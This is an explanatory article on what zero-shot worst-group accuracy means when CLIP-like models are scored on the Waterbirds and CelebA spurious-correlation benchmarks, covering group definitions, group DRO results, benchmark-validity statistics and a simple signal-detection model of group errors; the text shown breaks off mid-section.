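# What zero-shot worst-group accuracy measures when a model never saw the biased training split

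## What are zero-shot classification, worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds and CelebA?

Worst-group accuracy is a score for image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a few classes. An evaluator divides the test images into groups, measures the share of correct answers in each group and reports the lowest. The score is meant to catch classifiers that rely on an attribute that tends to accompany a class but does not define it. For example, a classifier trained on photographs in which gulls and ducks nearly always have water behind them may learn to recognise the water. It then does well on average, because most gulls in such photographs do have water behind them, but fails on a gull in a forest. Waterbirds and CelebA are two standard datasets for this check. In the training split (the images used for training) of each dataset, the class tends to go together with such an attribute,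 which is the background in Waterbirds and the person's gender in CelebA.

Papers now also report worst-group accuracy for models that never saw either training split. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in 2021. CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, and it can sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds given only two English sentences. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) tested eleven pretrained models on nine benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA. They wrote that it was "not obvious" that these models would fail as trained classifiers do, since they had not been trained on the benchmarks' training sets. They still found large gaps between average and worst-group accuracy on most of the benchmarks.

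The practice has since become routine. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, report the CelebA score for 194 models. *BiPrompt* (2026) proposes a way of adjusting prompts and images, and cites its higher score on Waterbirds and two similar datasets as proof that it mitigates "decision shortcuts". Researchers designed the score to expose what a model had learned from one dataset, but they now also report it for models that were never trained on that dataset. Whether it still means the same thing depends on how these models classify, how the score works and where the misleading correlation occurs in the two datasets.

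### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) pretrained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million image-text pairs, which they collected from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

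The model consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. In each training step, the model receives a batch of N = 32,768 images with their captions and has to match each caption to its image. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N correct pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N possible pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

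This procedure has no waterbird class and doesn't mark which part of a picture a caption refers to. If a photograph is captioned "mallards on the lake", both the ducks and the lake help to match it to its caption from among 32,768 candidates. Pretraining could therefore well leave CLIP with an association between waterbirds and water. But nobody deliberately introduced that association at a known strength, and outsiders can't simply count how often waterbirds appear with water because, as Sarridis and colleagues note, the dataset is proprietary.

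Zero-shot classification puts the matching of images to texts to a new use. For each class the evaluator writes a class prompt, a sentence that stands for the class. Zhang and Ré used the template "This is a picture of a [class_name]." for CLIP on Waterbirds, which gives one sentence for waterbirds and one for landbirds. The text encoder embeds the two prompts as *v*<sub>W</sub> and *v*<sub>L</sub>, and the image encoder embeds the picture as *u*. The evaluator then normalises the three vectors, that is, divides each by its own length so that only its direction counts. After that step the cosine similarity is just the dot product, and the prediction is the class whose prompt has the larger one:

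$$
f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{waterbird} & \text{if } \hat u\cdot \hat v_W > \hat u\cdot \hat v_L\\ \text{landbird} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here the hats mark normalised vectors. For example, if a picture had a similarity of 0.27 to the waterbird prompt and 0.25 to the landbird prompt, CLIP would answer "waterbird". CLIP can also attach a probability by dividing both similarities by a constant called the temperature and passing the results through a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.01, the difference of 0.02 would become a difference of 2, and the probability of "waterbird" would be 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or about 88%. The temperature changes the probabilities but not which prompt scores highest, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

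The condition in the formula is equivalent to *û* · (*v̂*<sub>W</sub> − *v̂*<sub>L</sub>) > 0. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier with no bias term, and that the text encoder generates its weights. A linear probe is also a linear classifier, but it learns its boundary from the frozen model's image embeddings of labelled birds. In the zero-shot case, the difference between the embeddings of two sentences determines the boundary. Changing a word in either sentence moves it, and nothing in the procedure checks that it falls between the two kinds of bird.

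In computer vision, "zero-shot" usually refers to categories of object that a model has never seen. Radford and colleagues use it more broadly, for datasets that a model has never seen, and CLIP's 400 million training pairs may well include many images of birds and celebrities. A zero-shot evaluation can also use labelled data. Zhang and Ré left CLIP's weights unchanged, but they tried several prompt templates per dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation split, the labelled images set aside for such choices.

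### Groups and the lowest accuracy among them

Write *y* for an image's class and *a* for the value of its attribute. A group is the set of all images that share one class and one attribute value, so two classes and two attribute values make four groups. If *D<sub>g</sub>* is the set of test images in group *g*, then

$$
\text{acc}_g=\frac{\text{number of images in } D_g \text{ that the model classifies correctly}}{\text{number of images in } D_g},\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g .
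$$

The definition of worst-group accuracy doesn't involve training, but the choice of groups connects it to training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set out to train models for the lowest possible error on the worst group. They chose the groups using prior knowledge of a spurious correlation, an association between an attribute and a class that holds in some data but does not define the class. They expected a model that had learned the association from the training data to do badly in the groups where the association does not hold. Such a model follows a shortcut, a decision rule that uses the attribute in place of the class.

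Figures for CLIP itself make the arithmetic concrete. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the accuracy of OpenAI's model in each of the four Waterbirds groups:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The worst-group accuracy is 70.1%, for waterbirds on land, and the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies is 87.0%. Accuracy is lower on the "wrong" background for both kinds of bird, by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds, and the paper interprets these drops as a sign of sensitivity to spurious correlations. That interpretation depends on all four group accuracies. From the 70.1% alone, a reader could not tell which group was worst, or whether accuracy for waterbirds on water was 88% or 71%. If it were 71%, the background would hardly matter for waterbirds. Papers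 usually report the average accuracy and the gap alongside the minimum, as *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) does, but readers cannot recover the other group accuracies from these figures.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the photographs in one older dataset and pasting each bird onto a scene from another. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which labels each bird's species and includes the pixel-level masks they used to cut the birds out. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of pictures of scenes. Water backgrounds show an ocean or natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. A bird counts as a waterbird if it is a seabird, such as an albatross, gull or puffin, or a waterfowl, such as a mallard or grebe. Every other bird counts as a landbird.

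The makers of Waterbirds composed every picture, so they could choose how strongly bird type correlated with background. In the training split, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the validation and test splits, they placed half of each class on each background. The table shows the resulting numbers of images. Two papers on training methods, *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *SAGE* (2026), report the same numbers.

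| Waterbirds group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

A rule that classifies birds by the background alone gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95%. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) fits a model to the lowest average error on its training data, and on this split a model can get most of the way to zero error by using the background. On the test split, the background rule gets exactly half of the images right, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

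The test split divides each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, but it has three and a half times as many landbirds as waterbirds. *SAGE* nevertheless describes the validation and test splits as "approximately group-balanced". In the training split, waterbirds make up 85% of the birds on water and under 2% of the birds on land. In the test split they make up 22% on both, so the background no longer helps to predict the class. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a later paper on the same problem that reuses these splits, describes the same even placement in validation and test.

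Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test split because keeping the 95% correlation would have left only about 64 waterbirds on land, too few for a reliable estimate. The balancing has a larger consequence for zero-shot models, one they had no reason to consider in 2019. Only the training split contains the correlation, and CLIP is not trained on that split. It is tested on images in which bird and background are unrelated, and at most the evaluator used similarly balanced validation images to choose a prompt. If CLIP still labels too many birds on water as waterbirds, that tendency must come from its pretraining data or the prompts.

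The usual definition of a spurious attribute is ambiguous for CLIP. Sarridis and colleagues define it as an attribute that correlates with the label "in the training distribution" but has no causal relation to it. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, that distribution is the Waterbirds training split, and anyone can check the 95% against the table. For CLIP, it could mean the same split, which had no influence on the model, or the 400 million web pairs CLIP was trained on, where the strength of the correlation is unknown.

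### CelebA

CelebA consists of real photographs, and nobody deliberately created its correlation between hair colour and gender. According to MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the dataset's official page, it holds 202,599 face images of 10,177 people, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues turned it into a test like Waterbirds, with *Blond_Hair* as the class and *Male* as the attribute that should not affect the prediction. They call the two classes "blond" and "dark", though the second contains everyone without the blond label. Zero-shot evaluators have to describe this second class in words. Sarridis and colleagues wrote prompts for dark, black, brown, red, grey and auburn hair, and added "brunette" and "bald".

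The group sizes below again come from *Mind the GAP* and *SAGE*, which agree on them.

| CelebA split | Blond women | Blond men | Other women | Other men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 22,880 | 1,387 | 71,629 | 66,874 | 162,770 |
| Validation | 2,874 | 182 | 8,535 | 8,276 | 19,867 |
| Test | 2,480 | 180 | 9,767 | 7,535 | 19,962 |

In CelebA's training split, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Women make up 94% of the blond people but only about half of the rest, whereas the two classes in Waterbirds are skewed in opposite directions. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, while always answering "not blond" would be right on 85%. Gender therefore can't substitute for hair colour the way the background can substitute for the bird. It is useful mainly in doubtful cases, where "not blond" is the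 safer guess for a man.

Sagawa and colleagues kept CelebA's official splits because they could not create more photographs of blond men, so the imbalance is present throughout the dataset. In the test split, 20% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, close to the training figures. A zero-shot model that never saw the training split is still tested on images in which gender and hair colour are correlated. The unequal group sizes do not directly affect the score, because accuracy is calculated separately for each group, but they make it less precise. The smallest group, blond men, has 180 photographs, and Sarridis and colleagues note that it typically has the lowest accuracy. When it does, each of those photographs accounts for more than half a percentage point of the published result.

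## What does a low score show about a trained model, and which part of that reasoning survives without training?

Suppose that a classifier trained on Waterbirds does well on average and badly on waterbirds on land. The usual explanation is that it learned to use the background, and the argument for this has four premises:

1. Researchers know how strongly bird type and background go together in the training split (95%).
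2. They fitted the classifier to that split, where using the background lowers the training error.
3. In the test split, the background carries no information about the bird.
4. A classifier trained in another way does much better on the same test images.

Fitting a classifier to a training split where background is known to correlate with bird type supplies a cause for a low worst-group score. The balanced test split shows the effect, because a classifier that uses the background gains accuracy on some birds there and loses it on others. Comparison with another classifier rules out the possibility that the worst group's pictures are simply too hard. A zero-shot evaluation of CLIP produces the same kind of score, but nobody fitted CLIP to the training split.

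### Ordinary training against group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues supplied the main evidence. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on Waterbirds and CelebA in two ways. One was ordinary training. The other was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which aims at the worst group directly. Write *L<sub>g</sub>*(θ) for the average loss (a measure of error) of a network with weights θ on the training images of group *g*, *n<sub>g</sub>* for the number of those images and *n* for the size of the whole training split. The two methods then solve

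$$
\text{ordinary training: }\ \min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)\qquad\qquad \text{group DRO: }\ \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).
$$

In ordinary training on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the total weight, so a network can misclassify them with little increase in its average loss. In group DRO, they count as much as any other group once their loss is the highest. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, and scales each update by the weight of the image's group. It needs group labels for the training images but not for the test images.

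Sagawa and colleagues also varied the amount of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training images perfectly. They used either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping, which ended training after one pass through the images. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Training method | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
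|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

With standard settings, the ordinary Waterbirds classifier got every training image right, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It misclassified 40% of the worst group in the test split, so it had memorised the exceptions without learning to recognise new ones. A strong regularisation penalty makes memorising harder, and with it, ordinary training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst group even among the training images. After a single pass through the training data, worst-group test accuracy was 6.7%, close to the zero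 that a pure background rule would score.

Regularised group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.0% on the same test images, so those images were not too hard. Another possible explanation for the low score is that the pretrained weights of Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 already contained some association between waterbirds and water. But both methods started from the same weights and used the same images, so the difference between 21.3% and 84.6% comes from training on the Waterbirds split with different objectives.

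For CelebA the argument is weaker, even with a trained classifier, because the test split has the same skew as the training split and the background premise doesn't apply. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) lists only Waterbirds, among the datasets it compares, as having a distribution shift (a difference in make-up between splits). Researchers don't always distinguish the two cases. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), for example, describes both datasets as available only in biased form, which is true of CelebA but not of the balanced validation and test images in Waterbirds.

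The rarity of blond hair is a more serious problem. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) points out that only 15% of CelebA's training images are in the class "blond". A classifier can therefore lower its training error by favouring "not blond" for everybody, and that alone will make it misclassify many blond men. To correct this, the same paper balanced the classes but not the groups. Zhang and Ré quote its worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 79.9% when training discards images from the larger class, and 82.9% when it draws on both classes equally often. Sagawa and colleagues got 83.3% by giving equal weight to all four groups, and 47.8% from the best ordinary classifier in the same search.

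Balancing the classes raises worst-group accuracy almost as much as balancing the groups too, even though it leaves blond hair correlated with gender. CelebA's group sizes imply that 65% of the women and 11% of the men would be blond in a class-balanced training set. The studies tuned their classifiers separately, so differences of a few points mean little, but tuning is unlikely to explain an improvement of more than 30 points. Much of the shortfall behind the 41.1% in the table may therefore come from the rarity of blond hair rather than from any use of gender. The score shows that training on the skewed split did the damage, but not which feature of the split was responsible.

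### What a benchmark has to do, and the statistic K

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked when such a dataset is a meaningful test at all. They had noticed that the benchmarks disagree. In a published comparison of 22 training methods, the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in different surroundings. They proposed three conditions for a valid benchmark:

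- Ordinary training fails on it, in the sense that accuracy differs clearly between groups.
- It separates methods, giving them different worst-group accuracies.
- It agrees with similar benchmarks about which methods are better, and disagrees with dissimilar ones.

One check for failure is the standard deviation of an ordinarily trained model's group accuracies, which was 12.7 percentage points on Waterbirds and 23.6 on CelebA. It was only 0.65 on ImageNetBG, which, like Waterbirds, is meant to test reliance on backgrounds. Across methods, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points on Waterbirds and 13.9 on CelebA.

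Agreement with similar benchmarks is harder to check, because someone has to say which benchmarks are similar. Bell and colleagues argued that the strength of the correlation is not enough. If noise covered every background in Waterbirds, background and bird type would still correlate at 95% on paper, but no model could use the fact. What matters as well is how easily a given model can learn the attribute and how easily it can learn the class. They combined all this in one statistic:

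$$
K=\log\frac{P\left(Y^{\text{WG}}\mid X^{\text{WG}},\,M_{\text{RW}}\right)}{P\left(Y^{\text{WG}}\mid X^{\text{WG}},\,M_{\text{ERM}}\right)}
$$

Here *X*<sup>WG</sup> and *Y*<sup>WG</sup> are the test images of the worst group and their correct labels. *M*<sub>ERM</sub> is a network after ordinary training. *M*<sub>RW</sub> is the same network after reweighted training, which weights each image in inverse proportion to the size of its group. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a landbird on land about 1.4. K is positive if the reweighted network gives the worst group's correct labels a higher probability than the ordinary network. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, the highest value among the datasets examined.

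They tested the statistic on altered versions of the datasets. K rose when they strengthened the correlation and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. K also rose when they added noise to the birds instead, because the background is more useful to a network that can't make out the bird.

Bell and colleagues also made Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with streets and fields in place of water and forest. Its K is also 1.32, and an ordinarily trained network's group accuracies vary slightly more on it than on Waterbirds. There is no obvious reason why earlier training would have taught a network to associate gulls with one of these settings and woodpeckers with the other. The result is therefore good evidence that a trained classifier's failure follows whatever correlation the split contains.

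None of this reasoning applies to a model that was never trained on the split. The first condition is about ordinary training, and a zero-shot model has had none on these images. The same standard deviation, computed from the four group accuracies that *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* gives for CLIP on Waterbirds, is about 11 points, close to the 12.7 of Bell and colleagues. But they knew their spread came from a network trained on data with a 95% skew, while CLIP's spread still needs an explanation.

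K is undefined for a zero-shot model for a similar reason. K compares two models that both learn from the training split, and reweighted training takes its weights from the group sizes in that split. A zero-shot model has no such images to reweight. Putting CLIP's zero-shot classifier in the denominator and leaving a reweighted classifier in the numerator would compare a classifier that learned from 4,795 labelled pictures with one defined by two sentences. Anything that made those sentences a poor guide to the labels would then raise the ratio. Without K, the third condition also has no measure of similarity.

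The remaining part of the reasoning is that the benchmark separates methods, which we can check for zero-shot models. Zhang and Ré report worst-group accuracies between 25.7% and 47.0% for five CLIP models on Waterbirds, so the benchmark does separate these models, though possibly by how well they recognise birds.

MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues had also turned into a test for spurious correlations, failed the check on agreement. Bell and colleagues criticised "its adoption for an unintended purpose" rather than the dataset itself, and that criticism also fits the present case.

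### Why one might expect a zero-shot model to do well

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, gives a reason to expect high scores from zero-shot models. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lose a lot of accuracy on seven other datasets that contain many of the same kinds of object. A common explanation is that these classifiers exploit correlations peculiar to ImageNet. The paper argues that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit a correlation that holds only in a specific distribution, because it has not trained on that distribution. In the paper's tests, zero-shot CLIP reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 75%.

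"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" also describes fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the seven other datasets fell slightly. The paper raises the possibility that the gain came mainly from spurious correlations but gives no confident answer.

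"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" argues that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit correlations that hold only on a distribution it wasn't trained on. This applies to the exact 95% skew in Waterbirds, because only the training split has it and CLIP never saw that split. But water behind ducks and gulls is common in photographs generally, and a footnote in the paper warns that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations that its pretraining data share with the evaluation data. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the footnote is more relevant than the claim it qualifies, because both benchmarks use associations that a large web collection could easily contain.

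Bird type and background are uncorrelated in the balanced test split of Waterbirds, so the pretraining data cannot share a correlation with that split. If CLIP associated waterbirds with water, that would still lower its accuracy on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

### The same embeddings with and without training on the split

Zhang and Ré had doubted that zero-shot models would fail as trained ones do, but they found low scores. They also ran the comparison most useful here, testing three methods on CLIP embeddings that they computed once with a frozen image encoder. The first was the zero-shot classifier, and the second was a linear probe fitted to the skewed training split by ordinary training. The third was their own contrastive adapter, a small network that transforms the embeddings. It is trained with class labels to pull together images of the same class whose embeddings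 are far apart. The table gives their results in per cent for two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and the other with ViT-L/14, a larger network of a different design.

| CLIP version and classifier | Waterbirds worst group | Waterbirds average | CelebA worst group | CelebA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 36.6 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| ResNet-50, linear probe | 7.9 | 93.5 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
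| ResNet-50, contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 25.7 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 71.9 |
| ViT-L/14, linear probe | 65.9 | 97.6 | 28.3 | 94.7 |
| ViT-L/14, contrastive adapter | 86.9 | 96.2 | 84.6 | 90.4 |

The paper reports two figures inconsistently. An appendix table gives 49.8% instead of 36.6% for the ResNet-50's zero-shot worst group on Waterbirds, with an average of 91.0%. Both figures are far above the probe's 7.9%, so the comparison holds. The introduction says that a CLIP ResNet-50 gets only 6.0% of the worst group right on CelebA, but the tables give that result for Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs, and 74.0% for CelebA. The correction matters because it shows that a worst-group accuracy of 6.0% can occur on a benchmark that wasn't built around a background or other spurious attribute. The groups in Living-17 are subclasses, such as gibbons and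 gorillas within the class of apes.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy for the ResNet-50 version falls by 62.1 points when a probe replaces the zero-shot classifier. Both use the same images and embeddings, and Zhang and Ré chose both the prompt and the probe's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images. The difference is that the zero-shot classifier's boundary between the classes comes from two sentences, while the probe's comes from the skewed training split. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of fitting a linear boundary to that split. For a trained classifier, this is very direct confirmation of the original argument, subject to the reservation about the rarity of blond hair that applies to all training on CelebA.

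The averages suggest what went wrong in each case. The probe is right on 94.7% of all images, and blond men are the only group small enough to have 88% errors without pulling the average below 90%, so the probe calls most blond men "not blond". The zero-shot classifier makes a different mistake. Its average is 81.9%, lower than the 87% it would get by calling everyone "not blond". No group's accuracy is below 74%, so CLIP gets at least 74% of the blond people right and must label roughly a fifth of the people without blond hair as blond.

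Zhang and Ré also combined the probe with the zero-shot classifier, and the mixture reached 85.6% in CelebA's worst group, higher than either classifier alone. We would expect this if each classifier had a threshold offset, an overall tilt towards one class, with one tilted towards "not blond" and the other towards "blond". A reader who saw only their separate worst-group accuracies, 11.9% and 74.0%, might take them for a strong and a weak case of the same bias.

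On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 version's worst-group accuracy falls from 36.6% with zero-shot classification to 7.9% with the probe. The probe replaces the zero-shot boundary with a new one instead of adding a shortcut to it, so the two classifiers may fail on different birds, or even on different groups. We therefore can't attribute 28.7 points of the error to the training split and the rest to pretraining.

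For the larger model, ViT-L/14, fitting a probe to the same skewed split raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.7% to 65.9%. If the low zero-shot score measured only how much the model relied on backgrounds, we wouldn't expect it to improve after training on data in which the background matches the label 95% of the time. A better explanation is that the probe learned from labelled examples both which birds count as waterbirds in this dataset and that the background is a useful cue. For this model, the first helped the worst group more than the second hurt it. On CelebA, fitting a probe lowered the score for both versions of the model.

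The contrastive adapter reached between 83.7% and 90.0% in the worst group, for both versions and on both datasets. It used the same frozen embeddings, so they must contain enough information to classify most of the worst group correctly. A zero-shot score of 36.6% therefore can't be due to CLIP's image encoder failing to distinguish the two kinds of bird. It is still unclear why the boundary between the two prompts separates them so poorly. The reason could be an association with backgrounds from the pretraining data, prompts that fit the dataset's classes poorly, or a threshold offset towards landbirds.

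The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also depends partly on the training split. Sagawa and colleagues made the groups in the Waterbirds test split closer in size than those in the training split, so they computed the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training split. Zhang and Ré must have used a similar weighting, because they report an average of 93.5% for a probe with 7.9% accuracy in its worst group. The smallest group makes up 11% of the test images, so that probe's unweighted average over the test split could be at most 90%.

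Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training split estimates a trained classifier's accuracy on new, similar data, but it has no such meaning for CLIP, which never saw that split. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports four group accuracies, the lowest of which is 70.1%. Their average is 96.1% with training shares, 91.3% with test shares and 87.0% with equal weights, so the gap between the average and the worst group is 26, 21 or 17 points for the same predictions.

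### The four premises for a zero-shot model

The table sets the premises against the three cases.

| Premise | Network trained on Waterbirds | Zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds | Zero-shot CLIP on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers know the correlation in the data the model learned from | Yes, 95% | No | No |
| They fitted the model to data with that correlation | Yes | Not to this split; the correlation in the pretraining data is unknown | Not to this split; the correlation in the pretraining data is unknown |
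| The test split breaks the correlation | Yes | Yes, the test images have none | No, 20% of women and 2% of men are blond |
| Another classifier does much better on the same images | Yes, with the same labelled images and a different objective | Yes, but it also learned from labelled images | Yes, but it also learned from labelled images |

Only the premise about the test split fully holds for CLIP on Waterbirds, and it describes the images, not the model. Comparing CLIP with another classifier provides weaker evidence than it does for trained models. When Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training, both networks had the same labelled pictures, and only the objective changed. A contrastive adapter has a different objective from the zero-shot classifier, but it has also seen thousands of labelled examples. Its higher score may mean that it no longer relies on the background,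 or that it has learned how the dataset's makers separated waterbirds from landbirds. The comparison shows that a better boundary exists in CLIP's embeddings, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the zero-shot boundary.

The original argument uses its two premises about training to identify the cause of a low score, and both premises are false for CLIP. A revised argument could replace the training split with the pretraining data. On this account, waterbirds and water tend to appear together in CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, pretraining taught CLIP to use that association, and the test images reveal it. This is plausible, but it needs separate evidence about what pretraining taught the model, because it would be circular to infer the association from the low score and then use it to explain that score.

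Published work often takes the step without that evidence. Sarridis and colleagues use zero-shot worst-group accuracy to measure "robustness to spurious correlations" and describe it as the accuracy of the subgroup that such correlations affect most. *StarFT* (2025), which proposes a way to fine-tune CLIP-like models without using the benchmarks, treats zero-shot results on them as a measure of the "spuriosity inherent in fine-tuned models". On Waterbirds, the method narrowed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 61.19 to 49.88 points and improved both accuracies. Either less reliance on backgrounds or better recognition of birds on every background would produce this result.

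A low zero-shot score shows that the model, with the given prompts, misclassifies a large share of one group. This matters to anyone who wants to use the model on such images, whatever the cause. If a classifier trained on the same embeddings does well, the low score also shows that the prompts leave much of the available information unused.

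## Which kinds of error can lower worst-group accuracy?

CLIP may label a gull in a forest as a landbird because of the trees, because it favors "landbird" whatever the picture shows, or because it has trouble telling gulls from woodpeckers on any background. Each of these faults lowers accuracy for waterbirds on land, and therefore worst-group accuracy if that is the worst group. But the faults affect the other three groups differently, so a reader can often distinguish them by comparing all four group accuracies, though not from the minimum alone.

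### A simple model of the four groups

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from the papers on Waterbirds. Its form comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose that a classifier gives each image a "waterbird" score *s* and answers "waterbird" when the score exceeds a threshold *t*. The score is

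$$
s = y\,\frac{d}{2} + a\,\frac{b}{2} + \varepsilon ,
$$

where *y* is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and *a* is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The class separation *d* is the distance between the average scores of the two kinds of bird on the same background. The background effect *b* is the rise in the average score when water replaces land behind the same kind of bird. The last term, *ε*, stands for everything else that varies between pictures, such as pose and lighting. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which fixes the unit for *d*, *b* and *t*.

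A positive *t* is a threshold offset towards "landbird", and a negative *t* is one towards "waterbird". For CLIP, *s* would be a rescaled difference between the image's cosine similarities to the two prompts. CLIP always compares that difference with zero, so an offset arises when one prompt tends to get higher similarities than the other regardless of the image. This shifts the scores instead of the threshold, but the predictions are the same.

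A waterbird on land has an average score of (*d* − *b*)/2, and the classifier gets it right if (*d* − *b*)/2 + *ε* > *t*. The probability of this is Φ((*d* − *b*)/2 − *t*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The same step for each group gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{waterbird on water: } & \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d+b}{2}-t\right) &\qquad \text{waterbird on land: } & \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d-b}{2}-t\right)\\
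\text{landbird on water: } & \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d-b}{2}+t\right) &\qquad \text{landbird on land: } & \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d+b}{2}+t\right).
\end{aligned}
$$

Φ rises with its argument, so the worst group is the one with the smallest argument. If *b* is zero or positive, neither group on its usual background can be worse than the same birds on the other background. That leaves (*d* − *b*)/2 − *t* and (*d* − *b*)/2 + *t*, and the smaller of these is (*d* − *b*)/2 − |*t*|. Therefore

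$$
\text{worst-group accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-b}{2}-|t|\right)\qquad (b\ge 0).
$$

Class separation and background effect enter this formula only through their difference. Raising *d* by one unit improves the score exactly as much as lowering *b* by one unit. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rise while the background effect stays the same or even grows.

Every combination with *d* − *b* = 2|*t*| scores 50%. The table shows three of them, with accuracies in per cent.

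| Classifier | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong background effect (*d* = 3, *b* = 3, *t* = 0) | 99.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Threshold offset (*d* = 3, *b* = 0, *t* = 1.5) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| No skill (*d* = *b* = *t* = 0) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The first classifier fails when bird and background don't match. The second doesn't use the background but misclassifies half of all waterbirds, and moving its threshold to zero would bring every group to 93.3% accuracy. The third predicts at random, so changing its threshold can't improve its worst-group accuracy.

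With all four accuracies, we can also work backwards. Let *z* be the number for which Φ(*z*) equals a group's accuracy, and label the groups by bird and then background, so that WL is a waterbird on land. The least-squares fit is

$$
d=\tfrac12\,(z_{WW}+z_{WL}+z_{LW}+z_{LL}),\quad b=\tfrac12\,(z_{WW}+z_{LL}-z_{WL}-z_{LW}),\quad t=\tfrac14\,(z_{LW}+z_{LL}-z_{WW}-z_{WL}).
$$

Four accuracies determine three quantities with one number to spare, which gives a modest check on whether the model fits.

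### Removing the background from CLIP's embedding

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) published the accuracies needed for this in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. They tested a CLIP model before and after disabling parts of its image encoder that respond to places. The model has a ViT-B/16 encoder and was trained on a subset of LAION-2B, a public collection of web images and captions, so it isn't OpenAI's original.

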